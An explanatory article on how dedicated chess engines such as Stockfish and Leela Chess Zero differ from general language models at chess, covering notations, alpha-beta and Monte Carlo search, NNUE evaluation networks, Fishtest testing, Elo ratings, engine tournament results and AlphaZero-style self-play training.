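# Dedicated Chess Engines and General Language Models at Chess

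## What separates a chess engine from a language model that plays chess?

A chess engine is a program built to choose chess moves. Its code contains the rules, and the strongest engines, such as Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), play far better than any human. A general language model, such as GPT, Gemini or Claude, is a program that continues text of every kind. It was not built for chess, but its training text included recorded games and writing about chess, and it can play by writing moves. Both now use neural networks, often of the same basic design. They differ in how they present a position to the network and whether code around the network enforces the rules.

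### One position, three systems

After the opening moves 1. e4 e5, in which each player moves the king's pawn two squares forward, White has 29 legal moves. The most common is knight to f3.

Stockfish receives a position as a line of text, such as `position startpos moves e2e4 e7e5`, followed by a `go` command that usually includes the players' clock times in milliseconds. It sets up the pieces on an internal board, calculates, and returns a line such as `bestmove g1f3`. Meyer-Kahlen's *UCI (=universal chess interface)* defines these commands for communication between an engine and the program that displays the board, and uses this same position as an example. In that example, the engine has examined 423 positions after looking three half-moves ahead, evaluates White as a fifth of a pawn ahead, and has a bishop move as its best so far. When the user stops the calculation later, the engine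 returns g1f3.

Leela responds to the same commands, but its code first translates the board into numbers for a neural network. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* describes the input as a stack of 8×8 grids, 112 in all. One grid has a 1 wherever a white pawn stands and a 0 everywhere else, and eleven more do the same for the other pieces. The rest hold the previous seven half-moves, the castling rights and the side to move. The network returns a probability for each of about 1,860 conceivable moves, and the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Leela then chooses a move using a search that draws on both outputs.

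A general language model may receive only the string "1. e4 e5 2.", with no board or clock, and will probably continue it with "Nf3", because so many game records continue that way. For example, the sample game in rec.games.chess' *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), a draw between Bobby Fischer and Boris Spassky, opens "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6". Some experimenters describe the position instead of giving the moves. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) gave each model a one-line description of the board and asked for the strongest move, with a short justification.

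### The notations

Four ways of writing chess recur in work on these systems:

| Notation | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FEN | one position | `rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq e6 0 2` |
| PGN | a whole game, with players, date and result | `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6` |
| SAN | one move, by piece and destination | `Nf3`, `O-O` (castling), `e8=Q` |
| UCI | one move, by start and end square | `g1f3`, `e1g1` (castling), `e7e8q` |

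The FEN line in the table is the position after 1. e4 e5. It lists the board from Black's back row to White's, with capitals for white pieces, small letters for black ones and digits for runs of empty squares. The rest shows that White is to move, both sides may still castle either way, and Black's pawn has just moved two squares, passing over e6. It also shows that no half-moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move and that this is move two. A FEN line leaves out the earlier moves, so a reader cannot tell whether the position has occurred before, which matters for draws by repetition.

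SAN is the notation used in chess books and PGN files. It is compact, averaging a little over three characters per move, but a writer needs to know the position to use it correctly. The 1994 standard gives the example of white knights on c3 and g1 that can both reach e2, so the writer must specify "Nce2" or "Nge2". If a black bishop on b4 pins the c3 knight against White's king, only the g1 knight can legally move to e2, and the move is written "Ne2". In UCI notation, the g1 knight's move is g1e2 in both cases.

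### Networks, tokens and search

A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program runs the network on examples and nudges the parameters to bring its output closer to the right answer. The transformer is a network design that works on a list of units called tokens. In each layer, a mechanism called attention sets how much information each token takes from each of the others.

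A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or sometimes a single character. In next-token prediction, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually followed. To produce a move, software picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again until the move is complete. A model can also be trained this way on chess games alone. *Decoding Chess Mastery* (2024) examines one such game-record model, Learning Chess Blindfolded by Toshniwal and colleagues, which has the same design as the small version of GPT-2 and takes only sequences of moves in UCI notation as input.

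Leela's current networks are transformers too, with the 64 squares as tokens. The project's older networks passed information between adjacent squares one step at a time, which Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) gives as the reason they had trouble with ideas that link distant squares. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) shows an example from the newer design in which a white rook on c1 attends directly to a pinned black knight on c5. Both engines and chatbots can therefore use transformers, so knowing that a system is a transformer reveals little about how it plays.

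An evaluation is a number that estimates how good a position is for one side. Engines usually give it in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, though the unit no longer literally measures pawns. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, an advantage of 1.00 pawn now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.00 means an almost certain draw. Leela's network has a value output and a policy output. The value output forecasts the result. In the simplest version, the code subtracts the probability of losing from the probability of winning, so 40% wins, 50% draws and 10% losses become 0.3. The policy output gives a probability for each move.

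Search means trying sequences of moves and replies before choosing a move. Each position examined is a node. With 30 moves available at every turn, six half-moves lead to 30⁶, or 729 million, positions, so engines must leave most possible lines unexplored. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which drops lines that cannot affect the choice, and pairs it with NNUE, an evaluation network small enough to run very fast on an ordinary processor. Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which concentrates on moves that score well on policy and value.

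A language model that answers immediately does not build a search tree. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, may produce lines such as "if Nf3, then Nc6". These lines are also text, and no code updates a board as the model writes them unless the model can call a chess program.

### Rules in code and rules inferred from text

An engine's code generates the legal moves, so its network doesn't have to learn which moves are legal. A language model has to infer this from text, unless the prompt lists the legal moves.

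Leela's network can assign probability to any of 1,860 moves, including moves of pieces that are not on the board. The search code then removes the illegal moves and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. After 1. e4 e5, 29 legal moves remain. Because of this filter, even a Leela network with random parameters would play only legal moves from its first game, though it would play very badly.

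A plain language model has no such filter for illegal moves. After 1. e4 e5, "Ke2" is legal but bad, while "Ke3" is illegal, and the two differ by a single character. The PGN standard bars illegal moves from the moves of a game, so game records contain almost only legal moves, and the model has to infer from them what the rules forbid. It also has to work out where every piece stands, since the records list moves and not positions. Its training text also includes the rules in plain English, but reciting that a king moves one square is easier than applying that rule on move 40 of a game represented only as text.

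The simplest text predictors, such as the models in *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), use at most the previous four tokens and have no access to the state of the game. The paper lists illegal moves among their limitations. Larger models do much better, but it helps to distinguish the ways their answers can fail. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) grades the output of Pythia, an open language model, on three increasingly strict tests: whether the text is a move that could be legal on some board, whether it is legal on the current board, and whether it matches an engine's choice.

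Experimenters can help a language model avoid illegal moves by listing the legal ones in the prompt. *ChessArena* (2025) found that such a list virtually eliminates illegal moves and improves results overall. However, models given the list often picked a move from it without analyzing the position, and they often chose a better move in the same position without the list. The paper illustrates this with a pair of answers from one model, Qwen3, which shows that the effect occurs but not how large it is. Chess code also has to compile the list, so a score obtained with it measures how well a model chooses among legal moves, but not whether the model knows which moves are legal.

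Notation also affects how many moves are counted as illegal. *Disentangling generalization and memorization* checked answers with a standard chess library and counted any malformed or ambiguous answer as illegal. A model that wrote "Ne2" when two knights could move there would fail, even if it had selected the right knight, so the paper also scored the UCI version of each answer.

Engines are also strict about their input. Since version 19, Stockfish validates the position it receives and, if it is invalid, prints an error and shuts down. A language model will usually continue an impossible game just as it would a real one.

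### From Deep Blue to language models

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Human experts decided which features of a position its evaluation counted and how much weight each received, and the program used alpha-beta search to look ahead and choose moves. Engines used this approach for two decades and became much stronger than human players.

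*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with no chess knowledge except the rules. It then beat Stockfish in a 100-game match without losing a game, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. Leela began soon afterwards as an open-source recreation of AlphaZero.

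Stockfish began using neural networks in August 2020, when its developers added NNUE, a type of network that Yu Nasu had designed two years earlier for shogi, or Japanese chess. The two engine traditions have since converged. The developers trained the network for Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

Work on language models at chess also dates from 2020, when Noever and colleagues adapted a general-purpose pretrained model to the game. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) reports that in the years since, transformers trained on chess data to predict the next token became strong players, while adapting general-purpose models "proved substantially more difficult".

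### What a rating measures

Most claims about strength come as Elo ratings. The Elo system converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If player A has the rating Ra and player B the rating Rb, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Equal ratings give 0.5. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and E = 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.909, or about 91%. This is a share of the available points, so a player can reach it in 100 games with 82 wins and 18 draws, or with 91 wins and 9 losses. The formula can also convert a result into a rating difference. In an example from Stockfish's FAQ, one engine beats another with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is plainly the better engine, but its score is 58.5%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 60 points. Large rating differences between strong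 engines are rare because they draw so often.

The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player in a pool leaves all the predictions unchanged. Somebody therefore has to anchor the scale by choosing one player's rating. Monroe and colleagues did this twice in one paper. For one tournament between networks, they fixed a rival's rating at its previously published value, and for another they set their baseline network's rating to 0.

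The lists of CCRL, a volunteer group that tests engines against one another, show how ignoring the anchor distorts comparisons. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces start on shuffled squares, and 3829 in Chess324, which also alters the starting position. The engine Dragon 3.3 has ratings of 3998 and 3734. Stockfish leads by 95 points on both lists, which corresponds to an expected score of about 63%. For the same two engines, subtracting Dragon's Chess324 rating from Stockfish's Fischer random rating gives a lead of 359 points and an expected score of 89%.

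Those two lists share a tester and many engines, but CCRL, Lichess, Chess.com and FIDE, the international chess federation, have much less in common. FIDE rates humans who play over a board. Chess.com uses a system called Glicko-1 and now lets new players choose their starting rating, while Lichess uses Glicko-2, starts everyone at 1500 and takes the colour of the pieces into account. Lichess warns against comparing the numbers directly, because the systems, their implementation and the players all differ. CCRL's engines play other engines, at set speeds and on standardised hardware. Without enough games between the pools, there is no way to align their scales, so the difference between a CCRL rating and a FIDE rating doesn't predict a score. The same caution applies to a language model's rating, which is relative to the opponents it played.

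Stockfish's developers do not give the engine a human rating, because measuring one would require a human to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins.

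## How does Stockfish choose a move?

Stockfish builds a tree of possible continuations, uses a small neural network to evaluate the positions at the ends of the branches, and plays the move that leads to the best position if the opponent replies well. Most of the engineering goes into doing this fast. According to Stockfish's notes for version 18, the engine searches more than 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware.

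### Building and cutting the tree

Stockfish stores the board as a set of 64-bit numbers called bitboards, with one bit per square. One number marks the pawns, another the knights, another all of White's pieces, and so on. To find the moves of White's knight on g1 after 1. e4 e5, the code looks up a prepared bitboard of the squares a knight can reach from there (e2, f3 and h3) and removes any that hold a white piece. This takes a few processor instructions. The code handles the other pieces in similar ways and discards moves that would leave White's king under attack, leaving 29 legal moves.

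For each of White's possible moves, Stockfish generates Black's replies, then White's answers to those, until it reaches positions that it evaluates directly. It then passes these values back up the tree. A position where White is to move takes the value of White's best option, and a position where Black is to move takes the value of the option that is worst for White.

Alpha-beta search gets the same result with far less work. Suppose Stockfish has gone through Black's replies to 2. Nf3 and found that the best one leaves White at +0.3. It then turns to 2. Qh5, where the first of Black's 26 legal replies it tries, 2... Nc6, leaves White at −0.5. Black would choose a different reply only if it were even better for Black, so 2. Qh5 is worth at most −0.5 to White. Since 2. Nf3 is already better than that, Stockfish skips the other 25 replies and everything that could follow them, without working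 out the exact value of 2. Qh5.

The method is named after two limits, alpha and beta, that it updates as it searches. Alpha is the score White is already guaranteed from the lines searched so far, +0.3 in this example. Beta is the lowest score to which Black can already hold White. The search abandons a position as soon as its value can no longer fall between the two.

How much this saves depends on the order of the moves. Had Stockfish tried a poor reply to 2. Qh5 first, it would have had to keep going until it found a good one. With *b* moves available at every turn, a search of *d* half-moves, and the best move always first, alpha-beta needs to evaluate only

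b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets round *d*/2 up and down. For 30 moves and two half-moves that is 59 positions instead of 900. For six half-moves it is 53,999 instead of 729 million. With the worst possible ordering, it saves nothing.

Stockfish gets a good move order by iterative deepening. It searches one half-move ahead, starts again and searches two, then three, and continues until its time runs out. The best move from each pass is searched first in the next. To order the remaining moves, Stockfish favours promising captures and quiet moves that caused cutoffs elsewhere in the tree. The repeated shallow searches take little time compared with the deepest one, and they ensure that the engine always has a move ready if it has to stop.

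The same position often arises by different routes. For example, 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bc4 and 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Nf3 lead to identical boards. Stockfish keeps a table of positions it has already searched, with the score, search depth and best move for each. When it meets a stored position, it can reuse the score if the earlier search was deep enough. Otherwise, it tries the stored move first. The table can use up to 32 terabytes of memory, though ordinary users give it a tiny fraction of that.

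### Pruning, reductions and quiet positions

At a given depth, a search with alpha-beta cutoffs chooses the same move as an exhaustive search. Stockfish searches much deeper than these cutoffs alone would allow because it also takes shortcuts that can make it miss the best move.

One shortcut is null-move pruning. Stockfish lets the side to move pass, which the rules of chess forbid, and searches the resulting position less deeply. If the opponent gets two moves in a row and still can't bring the score down to the limit for a cutoff, a real move would almost certainly keep the score above that limit too, so Stockfish stops searching the position. This reasoning fails when passing would be better than any legal move. Such positions are most common in endgames with few pieces, so Stockfish doesn't use the shortcut when the side to move has only its king and pawns.

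Late-move reductions rely on the ordering. The best move is usually among the first few in the list, so Stockfish searches later moves to a smaller depth. If one of them scores better than expected, the engine searches it again more deeply. Near the ends of branches, it also drops quiet moves when the position is already so bad that a quiet move is unlikely to rescue it. It extends the search when one move appears to be much better than every alternative. At a reported depth of 30, Stockfish has therefore followed some lines further than 30 half-moves and dropped most lines much sooner.

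Stopping at a fixed depth would also produce misleading evaluations. If a line ends with White's queen taking a protected pawn, White appears to be a pawn ahead, although Black can take the queen on the next move. Stockfish therefore extends each branch with captures and a few other forcing moves until the position settles, before applying the evaluation network.

Stockfish's search can also correct the network's estimates. Version 18 made heavy use of this technique, which its developers call correction history. When the search repeatedly finds that the network's first estimates were too high for positions that share a pattern, such as an arrangement of pawns, the code lowers its estimates for similar positions later in the same search. According to the release notes, this and other refinements improved Stockfish's handling of stalemates and fortresses (positions where the weaker side has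 a defence that the stronger side cannot break).

### The evaluation network

NNUE replaced most of Stockfish's handwritten evaluation formula in version 12. The prototype examined only about half as many positions per second as before, but it was still much stronger because its evaluations were much better. The developers removed the handwritten formula altogether in version 16.1.

The 2020 network, the easiest to follow, takes in the position twice, once from each king's point of view. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) explains that each view labels pieces "mine" or "theirs" instead of white or black, so the same weights work for both sides. Each input stands for a combination of my king's square, the kind of another piece, and that piece's square. There are 64 king squares, ten kinds of piece (five mine and five theirs, excluding kings) and 64 piece squares.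 With one spare input per king square, this makes 64 × (10 × 64 + 1) = 41,024 inputs per view. An input is 1 if its combination is on the board and 0 otherwise. At most 30 pieces besides the kings can be on the board, so at least 40,994 inputs in each view are 0.

The layer sizes come from *Stockfish NNUE*, and the weight counts follow from them:

| Layer | Numbers in | Numbers out | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
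| First layer, applied to each king's view | 41,024 | 256 | 10,502,144 |
| Second layer, on both results joined together | 512 | 32 | 16,384 |
| Third layer | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Output | 32 | 1 | 32 |

More than 99.8% of the weights are in the first layer, and Stockfish almost never has to compute that layer in full. Each input has its own vector of 256 weights. Since every input is 0 or 1, the layer's result is the sum of the vectors for the pieces on the board, plus a constant vector, and computing it requires no multiplication. Stockfish keeps this sum, which programmers call the accumulator, in memory.

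When White plays a knight from g1 to f3, only one piece changes square. In the half that belongs to White's king on e1, Stockfish subtracts the vector for "king on e1, my knight on g1" and adds the vector for "king on e1, my knight on f3". It does the same in Black's half, where the knight is one of "theirs". The update takes 1,024 additions and subtractions, none of them for the other 29 pieces. A capture requires one more vector subtraction in each half. A king move takes more computation because the king's square is part of every input in its own half, so Stockfish has to recompute that half's sum.

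The rest of the calculation is small. The network sets negative numbers to zero, caps large ones, and passes the 512 results through the remaining layers to get a single score. It uses 8-bit and 16-bit integers instead of the longer fractional numbers that most neural networks use. An ordinary modern processor can add sixteen 16-bit integers with one instruction, so it can add a vector of 256 with sixteen instructions.

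This design suits alpha-beta search particularly well. Neighbouring positions in the tree differ by one move, so there is nearly always a recent sum to update. Leela's much larger network runs on graphics processors, which are fastest when they receive many positions at once, but alpha-beta often needs the result for one position before it can choose the next.

Stockfish's developers have kept the design but changed nearly all the dimensions, numbering the architectures SFNNv1, SFNNv2 and so on. In 2021 they added the kings to the inputs, for a total of 45,056 per view in Stockfish 14, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. They also connected the first layer directly to the final score. The developers' note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210518-1606* (2021) explains that this lets the network learn piece values more directly. The previous network's scores had been too close to zero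 when one side was far ahead in material. Later that year they began mirroring the board so that the king is always on the right-hand half, which halved the size of the first layer, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* (2021) records.

According to the source code in Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, the first layer had grown from 256 outputs to 3,072 by the last versions before threat features were added, while the next two layers had 15 and 32 outputs. A wider first layer takes longer to update, but many of its outputs are zero for any given position. Since version 16, the code has saved time by skipping those zeros when it computes the next layer.

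### Threats and pawn pairs

The inputs described so far give the network the knight's square and the pawn's square separately, so its later layers, which are tiny, have to compute whether the knight attacks the pawn. Stockfish 18 adds threat features to these inputs, which supply such relations directly. In the developers' simplified definition, which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) reproduces, a threat input is active when one piece stands on a square that another piece attacks. Pieces of the same colour count too, so the inputs also include protection.

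The knight move from g1 to f3 shows why updating the threats takes time. Leaving out the kings, one pair disappears, because the rook on h1 no longer protects the knight, and six pairs appear. The rook now protects the bishop on f1, the queen and the g2 pawn protect the knight, and the knight attacks the pawn on e5 and protects the pawns on d2 and h2. Stockfish therefore makes seven changes for the threats in each half of the accumulator, in addition to the two for the knight's squares. It also has to find out which pairs have changed, including those that depend on a line opening between other pieces.

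The developers have since removed some of these features to save time and space. In February 2026, they dropped threats against kings, which saved about 0.8 updates per change to the accumulator and 13 megabytes of space, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026). Soon afterwards, they also removed threats made by kings.

The extra computation for the threat features seems to be most worthwhile when the engine has more time to search. In test games against the previous version, the features gained about 2 Elo points in very fast games, 4 in longer ones and 7 in the longest, calculated from the wins, losses and draws in the developers' note. One would expect this pattern from a slower but more accurate network. The figures are rough because the developers stopped each test once the result was clear.

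The work took more than half a year. According to the note, the engines Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess had versions of these features before Stockfish did.

In April 2026, Stockfish's developers extended the threat features to include pawns blocked by another pawn, such as those on e4 and e5 after 1. e4 e5. The features had left out these pairs because a pawn captures diagonally and so does not attack a pawn directly in front of it. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (2026), the code now treats the square in front of a pawn as threatened if another pawn occupies it. Stockfish 19 has a later architecture, SFNNv16, with what its release notes call pawn-pair features. The notes give no separate figure for how much computation these add. If each feature describes two pawns, as the name suggests, it can change only when a pawn moves or is captured, so most moves in the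 search would not change it. At the same time, the developers made the program smaller by removing redundant threat features.

### Training on Leela's evaluations

NNUE learns from positions paired with target scores. In 2020 there were millions of these examples. Stockfish 18's network learned from more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. The set for version 19, which a Leela network rescored, is larger.

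To rescore a position, the developers replace its old target with the Leela network's estimate. That network is far too slow for Stockfish to use during a game, but for rescoring it only has to run once per position. The developers then train NNUE to match these estimates as closely as a small, fast network can.

Stockfish's evaluation derives partly from Leela, its main rival, so the two engines don't judge positions independently when they play a match. Stockfish does use its own search, and it runs no Leela network when it plays. But if Leela's network misjudges some type of position, the error can pass into NNUE's training targets, and Stockfish then has to correct it through search.

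Version 19 also introduced quantization-aware training. Stockfish stores its network's weights as small integers, and rounding them after training makes the network slightly worse. The new method simulates the rounding during training, so the weights adapt to it.

An engine's strength depends on how fast its network runs as well as how accurate it is. In August 2026 the developers tried a different training algorithm, mainly to save computing time. Only about half of the resulting network's first-layer outputs were zero, compared with more than 60% before, so Stockfish could skip less work and ran more slowly. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) records that the new network failed a test of 376,800 very fast games. It easily passed a test that limited thinking by positions examined instead of seconds, which cancels out the loss of speed. It also passed two tests at long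 time limits, and the developers adopted it.

### How Fishtest accepts a change

Most changes to Stockfish add a point or two of Elo at best, too little to detect by watching games. Since 2013 the project has tested changes on Fishtest, which runs games between the old and new versions on volunteers' computers. By November 2026 Fishtest had played more than 10.3 billion games and used over 20,900 years of processor time.

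A November 2025 change to Stockfish made the code that looks up threat features slightly faster. It passed its test after 215,360 games, with 55,651 wins, 55,108 losses and 104,601 draws, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251130-2045* (2025). That is a score of 50.13%, or a gain of about 0.9 Elo.

Fishtest does not fix the number of games in advance. It compares two hypotheses, in this case that the change is worth nothing (H0) and that it is worth 2 points (H1), and keeps a running total called the log-likelihood ratio:

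LLR = ln( P(results if H1 is true) / P(results if H0 is true) )

Results that fit H1 better raise the total, and results that fit H0 better lower it. The change passes if the total reaches +2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. A contributor to the forum thread *SPRT questions* explains that these limits come from setting both error rates at 5%, since ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. A plainly good or bad change reaches a limit quickly, and the computers move on to the next one.

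The two points in H1 are in "normalized Elo", which measures the difference between two versions relative to the spread of their results. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that with this unit, the expected length of a test depends only on the chosen limits, not on the openings or the share of draws.

Fishtest also needs fewer games because it scores them in pairs. The two versions play each opening twice, swapping colours, and a pair yields 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points. If an opening strongly favours White, each version may win once, and the pair counts as level. Scoring the games separately would add a win and a loss that are little evidence of either version's strength. In the November test, the variance of a pair's average score works out at about 0.029, compared with about 0.064 if the two games were independent. Pairing therefore gives the same precision with less than half as many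 games.

A new feature normally has to pass a test in very fast games and another in slower ones. For a change that simplifies the code, the developers ask only for evidence that it does no real harm, and set the two hypotheses at −1.75 and +0.25. To tune numbers in the search code, they use another procedure that shifts many settings at random, plays games between versions with opposite shifts, and moves the settings towards the version that does better. Fishtest also uses statistics to flag volunteers' machines whose results look abnormal.

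The maintainers can accept a change that fails its tests. Version 16.1 introduced a second, smaller network that quickly evaluated positions where one side was far ahead. By 2026 it had none of the newer features, and the developers had to train and maintain it separately. Removing it failed two tests, apparently losing about 3 Elo in very fast games and half a point in very long ones, but the maintainers removed it anyway in May. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) argues that the removal slowed Stockfish by about 2.5%, and that slowdown alone should have lost more Elo than the tests showed, so the small network's poor evaluations must have been weakening the engine's play. It also cites a test game in which the old version misjudged a fortress, apparently because the large material difference sent every position to the small network.

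### How strong is Stockfish?

Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 in the developers' tests and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. A 44-point lead means an expected score of 56%. On CCRL's 40/15 list, where engines have 15 minutes for 40 moves, Stockfish was rated about 3650 in November 2026, the highest of any engine that runs on ordinary processors.

Other engines are close to Stockfish on some lists. In the Fischer random ratings that Banks posted as version 19 came out, Reckless stood 8 points above Stockfish 18, and Leela stood 13 points below it. The margins of error were 8 points for Reckless, 9 for Stockfish and 21 for Leela, so the list doesn't establish which is best.

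No human has played a serious match against Stockfish for years. In 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then the fifth-highest-rated player in the world, played four games against Stockfish 5. He had help from an older engine in two games and started a pawn ahead in the other two. Stockfish won each pair of games by 1½ to ½.

The best-known competition between engines is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which uses powerful hardware and long time limits. Each season ends with a Superfinal of 100 games between the top two engines. Stockfish and Leela have met in thirteen of these:

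| Season | Ended | Stockfish–Leela | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2019 | 50.5–49.5 | 81 |
| 15 | 2019 | 46.5–53.5 | 79 |
| 17 | 2020 | 47.5–52.5 | 71 |
| 18 | 2020 | 53.5–46.5 | 61 |
| 19 | 2020 | 54.5–45.5 | 73 |
| 20 | 2021 | 53–47 | 78 |
| 21 | 2021 | 56–44 | 74 |
| 23 | 2022 | 58.5–41.5 | 63 |
| 24 | 2023 | 52–48 | 64 |
| 25 | 2023 | 52–48 | 50 |
| 26 | 2024 | 57–43 | 52 |
| 27 | 2025 | 58.5–41.5 | 47 |
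| 28 | 2025 | 57.5–42.5 | 43 |

Stockfish won eleven of the matches and Leela two, both before Stockfish adopted NNUE. Over all 1,300 games Stockfish scored 697 points, or 53.6%, which corresponds to a lead of about 25 Elo. This figure depends on the hardware, because Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and Leela on graphics processors, and there's no neutral way to equate amounts of the two.

Draws have fallen largely because of the openings. According to the African Chess Confederation's report on Season 23, top engines had become so hard to separate that the organisers chose openings that clearly favour one side, and each engine plays both sides in turn. Stockfish therefore had the worse side from the start in many of the games it lost, and a match is decided by which engine can also avoid losing from that side.

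Leela has done better in TCEC's shorter events. It won the third Cup, a knockout tournament, by beating Stockfish in the final after Stockfish misplayed a drawn seven-piece endgame. It also won the eleventh Cup by 8.5 to 7.5, though Stockfish has won thirteen of the seventeen Cups. Leela won the sixth and seventh Swiss tournaments, where every engine meets many different opponents. In the seventh, it finished a point ahead of Stockfish 17, although the two drew their match. Leela won nine of its eleven matches, while Stockfish dropped points against lower-rated engines, according to Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7*. Stockfish won the eighth and ninth Swiss tournaments.

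Leela failed to reach the Superfinal in Season 29, which ended in April 2026. Stockfish beat Reckless there by 59 to 41, and Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* counts this as Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row. Leela had scored about 50% against Stockfish in the qualifying division, but Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, gives that score little weight because they played so few games. Blass also notes that Leela did better than Reckless in each of its six previous Superfinals.

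## How does Leela Chess Zero learn chess from the rules?

Leela Chess Zero learns by playing against itself. It starts from a neural network with random parameters, uses that network in a search to choose moves for both sides, and stores the games. A training program then adjusts the network to predict the search's move choices and who won, and the engine plays more games with the improved network. Leela's developers copied this loop from DeepMind's papers on AlphaZero. The code that runs the games contains the rules of chess, but the network receives no human games, opening theory or piece values.

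### The self-play loop

AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move of a training game, according to Silver and colleagues. Each simulation follows one line through the tree of moves, evaluates the position at its end and adds one visit to each move along the line. If 560 of the simulations from a position began with one move, 160 with another and 80 with a third, dividing by 800 gives those moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The engine stores these probabilities with the position, plays a move and continues until the game ends. The code then labels every position with the result for the side to move: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

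Each stored position now has a target for both of the network's outputs. The visit probabilities π are the target for the policy p, and the result z is the target for the value v. The training program changes the parameters θ to reduce a number called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises a wrong forecast. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the side to move won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The term −π · log p penalises a policy that differs from the search's visits. If the network's probabilities for the three moves were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, this term is 0.99. Its minimum is 0.80, which it reaches when the policy matches the visits. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant c. It discourages large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual positions.

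The search's visit counts are a better guide than the network's first guess because the search examines what happens after each move. Training moves the network's guess towards the result of an 800-simulation search. The next search then starts from a better guess, spends less time on bad moves, and produces better training targets.

A random network gives the search almost no useful guidance. But some of the first games still end in checkmate, and the search can find a mate in one without the network's help because the code scores finished games. The network can therefore begin by learning which positions are close to a decisive end. Searches that reach those positions then give useful values to the positions before them, so the network learns to evaluate positions further and further from the end of the game.

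A program that only plays itself could also settle on a few openings and never try better ones. During training, AlphaZero therefore added random noise to the policy at the start of each search. It also picked moves in proportion to their visits, so it would have played the three moves in the example 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. In matches, it always played the most visited move.

DeepMind used most of the computing power to play games, generating them on 5,000 of its TPU chips and training the network on 64 chips of a newer type. The chess run took nine hours and used 44 million games and 700,000 parameter updates, each based on 4,096 positions. AlphaZero's predecessor for Go generated games with its best network until a newer one beat it convincingly, but AlphaZero had no such test and always used the latest parameters.

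AlphaZero also learned shogi and Go, using the same algorithm and almost the same settings as for chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, describes it as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong.

### How the search decides where to look

Leela's Monte Carlo tree search adds one position to the tree at a time, then chooses again which line to explore. Older versions of the method played random moves to the end of the game to see who won, which is why it is called "Monte Carlo". Leela uses its neural network's evaluation of the position instead.

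For each move in the tree, the engine keeps the probability P that the policy gave it, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions examined after it. At every position along a line, it follows the move with the highest score, where

score = Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

N_total is the number of visits to the position from which the search is choosing a move, and the constant c sets how much the engine explores. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula favours moves with a high policy probability and few visits.

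Suppose the search has made 12 visits to the moves in a position and c is 1.5:

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.5 × 0.6 × √12 / 11 = 0.28 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.55 | 1.5 × 0.3 × √12 / 3 = 0.52 | 1.07 |

The engine examines B next, although the policy rates A as twice as likely. It follows B and then the best-scoring replies until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position and supplies a policy for its moves. The engine then goes back up the line, adding 1 to each N and updating each Q. It reverses the sign of the value at every half-move, because what is good for White is bad for Black.

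If the new position is bad for the side choosing between A and B, with a value of −0.20, B's average drops from 0.55 to 0.30. B's score is then 0.71 and A's is 0.80, so the next visit goes to A. If the value had been 0.55 again, B would have scored 0.96 and received another visit.

When time runs out, Leela plays the move with the most visits. A high average from only a few visits may reflect one or two lucky evaluations, but a move can collect many visits only if it keeps scoring well.

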